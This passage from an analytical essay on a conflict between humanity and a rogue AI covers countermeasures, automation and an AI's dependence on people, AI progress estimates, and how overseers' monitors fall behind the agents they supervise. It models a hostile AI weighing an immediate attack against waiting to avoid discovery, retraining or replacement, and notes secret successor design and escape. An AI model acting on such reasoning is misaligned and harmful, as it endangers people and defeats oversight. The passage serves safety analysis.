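- detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics
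- shutting down the global internet
- releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system

In principle, a state could do each of these quickly, without waiting for others to agree. But none is a reliable solution, according to a summary of the findings in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). All three have very uncertain effects and could also do catastrophic damage to people.

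Much of the difficulty is that people and AI depend on the same systems. Cutting the electricity would stop an AI's computers, but it would also stop water pumps and hospital equipment. People survived without electricity for most of history, though not in today's cities, so humanity could probably outlast an AI if both lost power, but a terrible number of people would die. Once the AI had its own generators, it might outlast humanity.

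### Automation and the AI's need for people

Supply lines would protect people less as robots took over maintenance, mining and manufacturing. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate this work, so a hostile AI might only have to wait for people to end its dependence on them.

Partial automation may not be enough for an AI to survive without people. A chip factory that needs no workers still stops if it runs out of a chemical that only people can make. An AI could stockpile such supplies, but they would have to last until it had built a replacement industry. An AI with two years of spare parts would fail if building that industry took five years, but it could survive if automation cut the time to 18 months.

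A sharp rise in the number of general-purpose robots, or in factories that can run without staff, would be a visible sign that the protection was weakening, even if AI models stayed the same. But people would find it hard to reverse the change, because by then they would rely on those factories too.

### Who gains from delay

Mack argues that a long war wears down a strong state because its people tire of the sacrifices. An AI could instead become stronger while it waited, since AI companies are still improving their systems quickly.

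The evaluator METR examined this pace from August to October 2026 by interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself causes about 80% of the current speed-up.

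The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. It discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

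If the central estimate is right, governments now fall further behind when they delay. If a safety law took two years to pass, as much progress would happen in that time as in four years at the earlier pace.

Faster progress does not necessarily help the AI that is waiting, because its developer may replace it with a newer model that has different goals. The AI could try to design its own successor, but *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that it would then have to solve the alignment problem in secret to make sure the successor shared its goals. If that seemed too risky, it might try to escape instead.

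Suppose an AI would have a 10% chance of winning if it attacked today and a 60% chance if it attacked in two years. Waiting improves its prospects only if it has more than a one-in-six chance of getting through those two years without being discovered, retrained or replaced. If the risk of one of these is 7% a month, its chance of lasting that long is about 17.5%, just enough to make waiting the better choice. At 10% a month, its chance is only 8%, and it would do better to attack at once.

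Good oversight could therefore provoke an earlier attack, but the AI would be much less likely to win. It might also deter the AI from attacking at all, if the AI preferred continued cooperation to a 10% chance of victory. People could use the same two years to improve their security and build AI systems they had better reason to trust, which would reduce the AI's later chance of winning to below 60%.

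Once fighting began, delay would favour whichever side could still produce what it needed. People hiding from an AI would need food and medicine, so a long conflict would be much harder for them if the AI held the farmland and ports. An AI cut off from chip factories would slowly lose machines as they broke down.

### Whether an overseer's lead lasts

The same pace of progress can erase an overseer's lead over the agents it supervises within months. A company that adopts the best closed model as its monitor starts about three months ahead of the best open-weight agents, by Raschka's measure. If that lag holds and the company keeps the monitor for a year, the best open-weight agents will be more capable than the monitor for the last nine months.

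Faster progress can widen the lead of an overseer that has access to the newest models and upgrades promptly. In May, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models lagged by four months, which equaled 8 points on its capabilities index. If the pace of progress doubled and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would grow to 16 points. A school or small company with an old monitor would fall further behind.

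The newest closed models may have no stronger overseer. A developer could use its best model to supervise the others, but it must first establish that it can trust that model. Suppose it tests each model for six months before using it as an overseer, and releases a new agent every three months. The overseer is then always two releases behind the newest agents. If progress doubles in speed, models improve as much during those six months of testing as they previously did in a year.

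The developer could test for less time, but it would then know less about its overseer. It could also release agents more slowly, at the risk of losing customers to a faster competitor. Measures such as keeping an agent off the internet do not require the overseer to be more capable than the agent, so they should still work after the overseer loses its lead. However, they rule out much of the work customers want agents to do.
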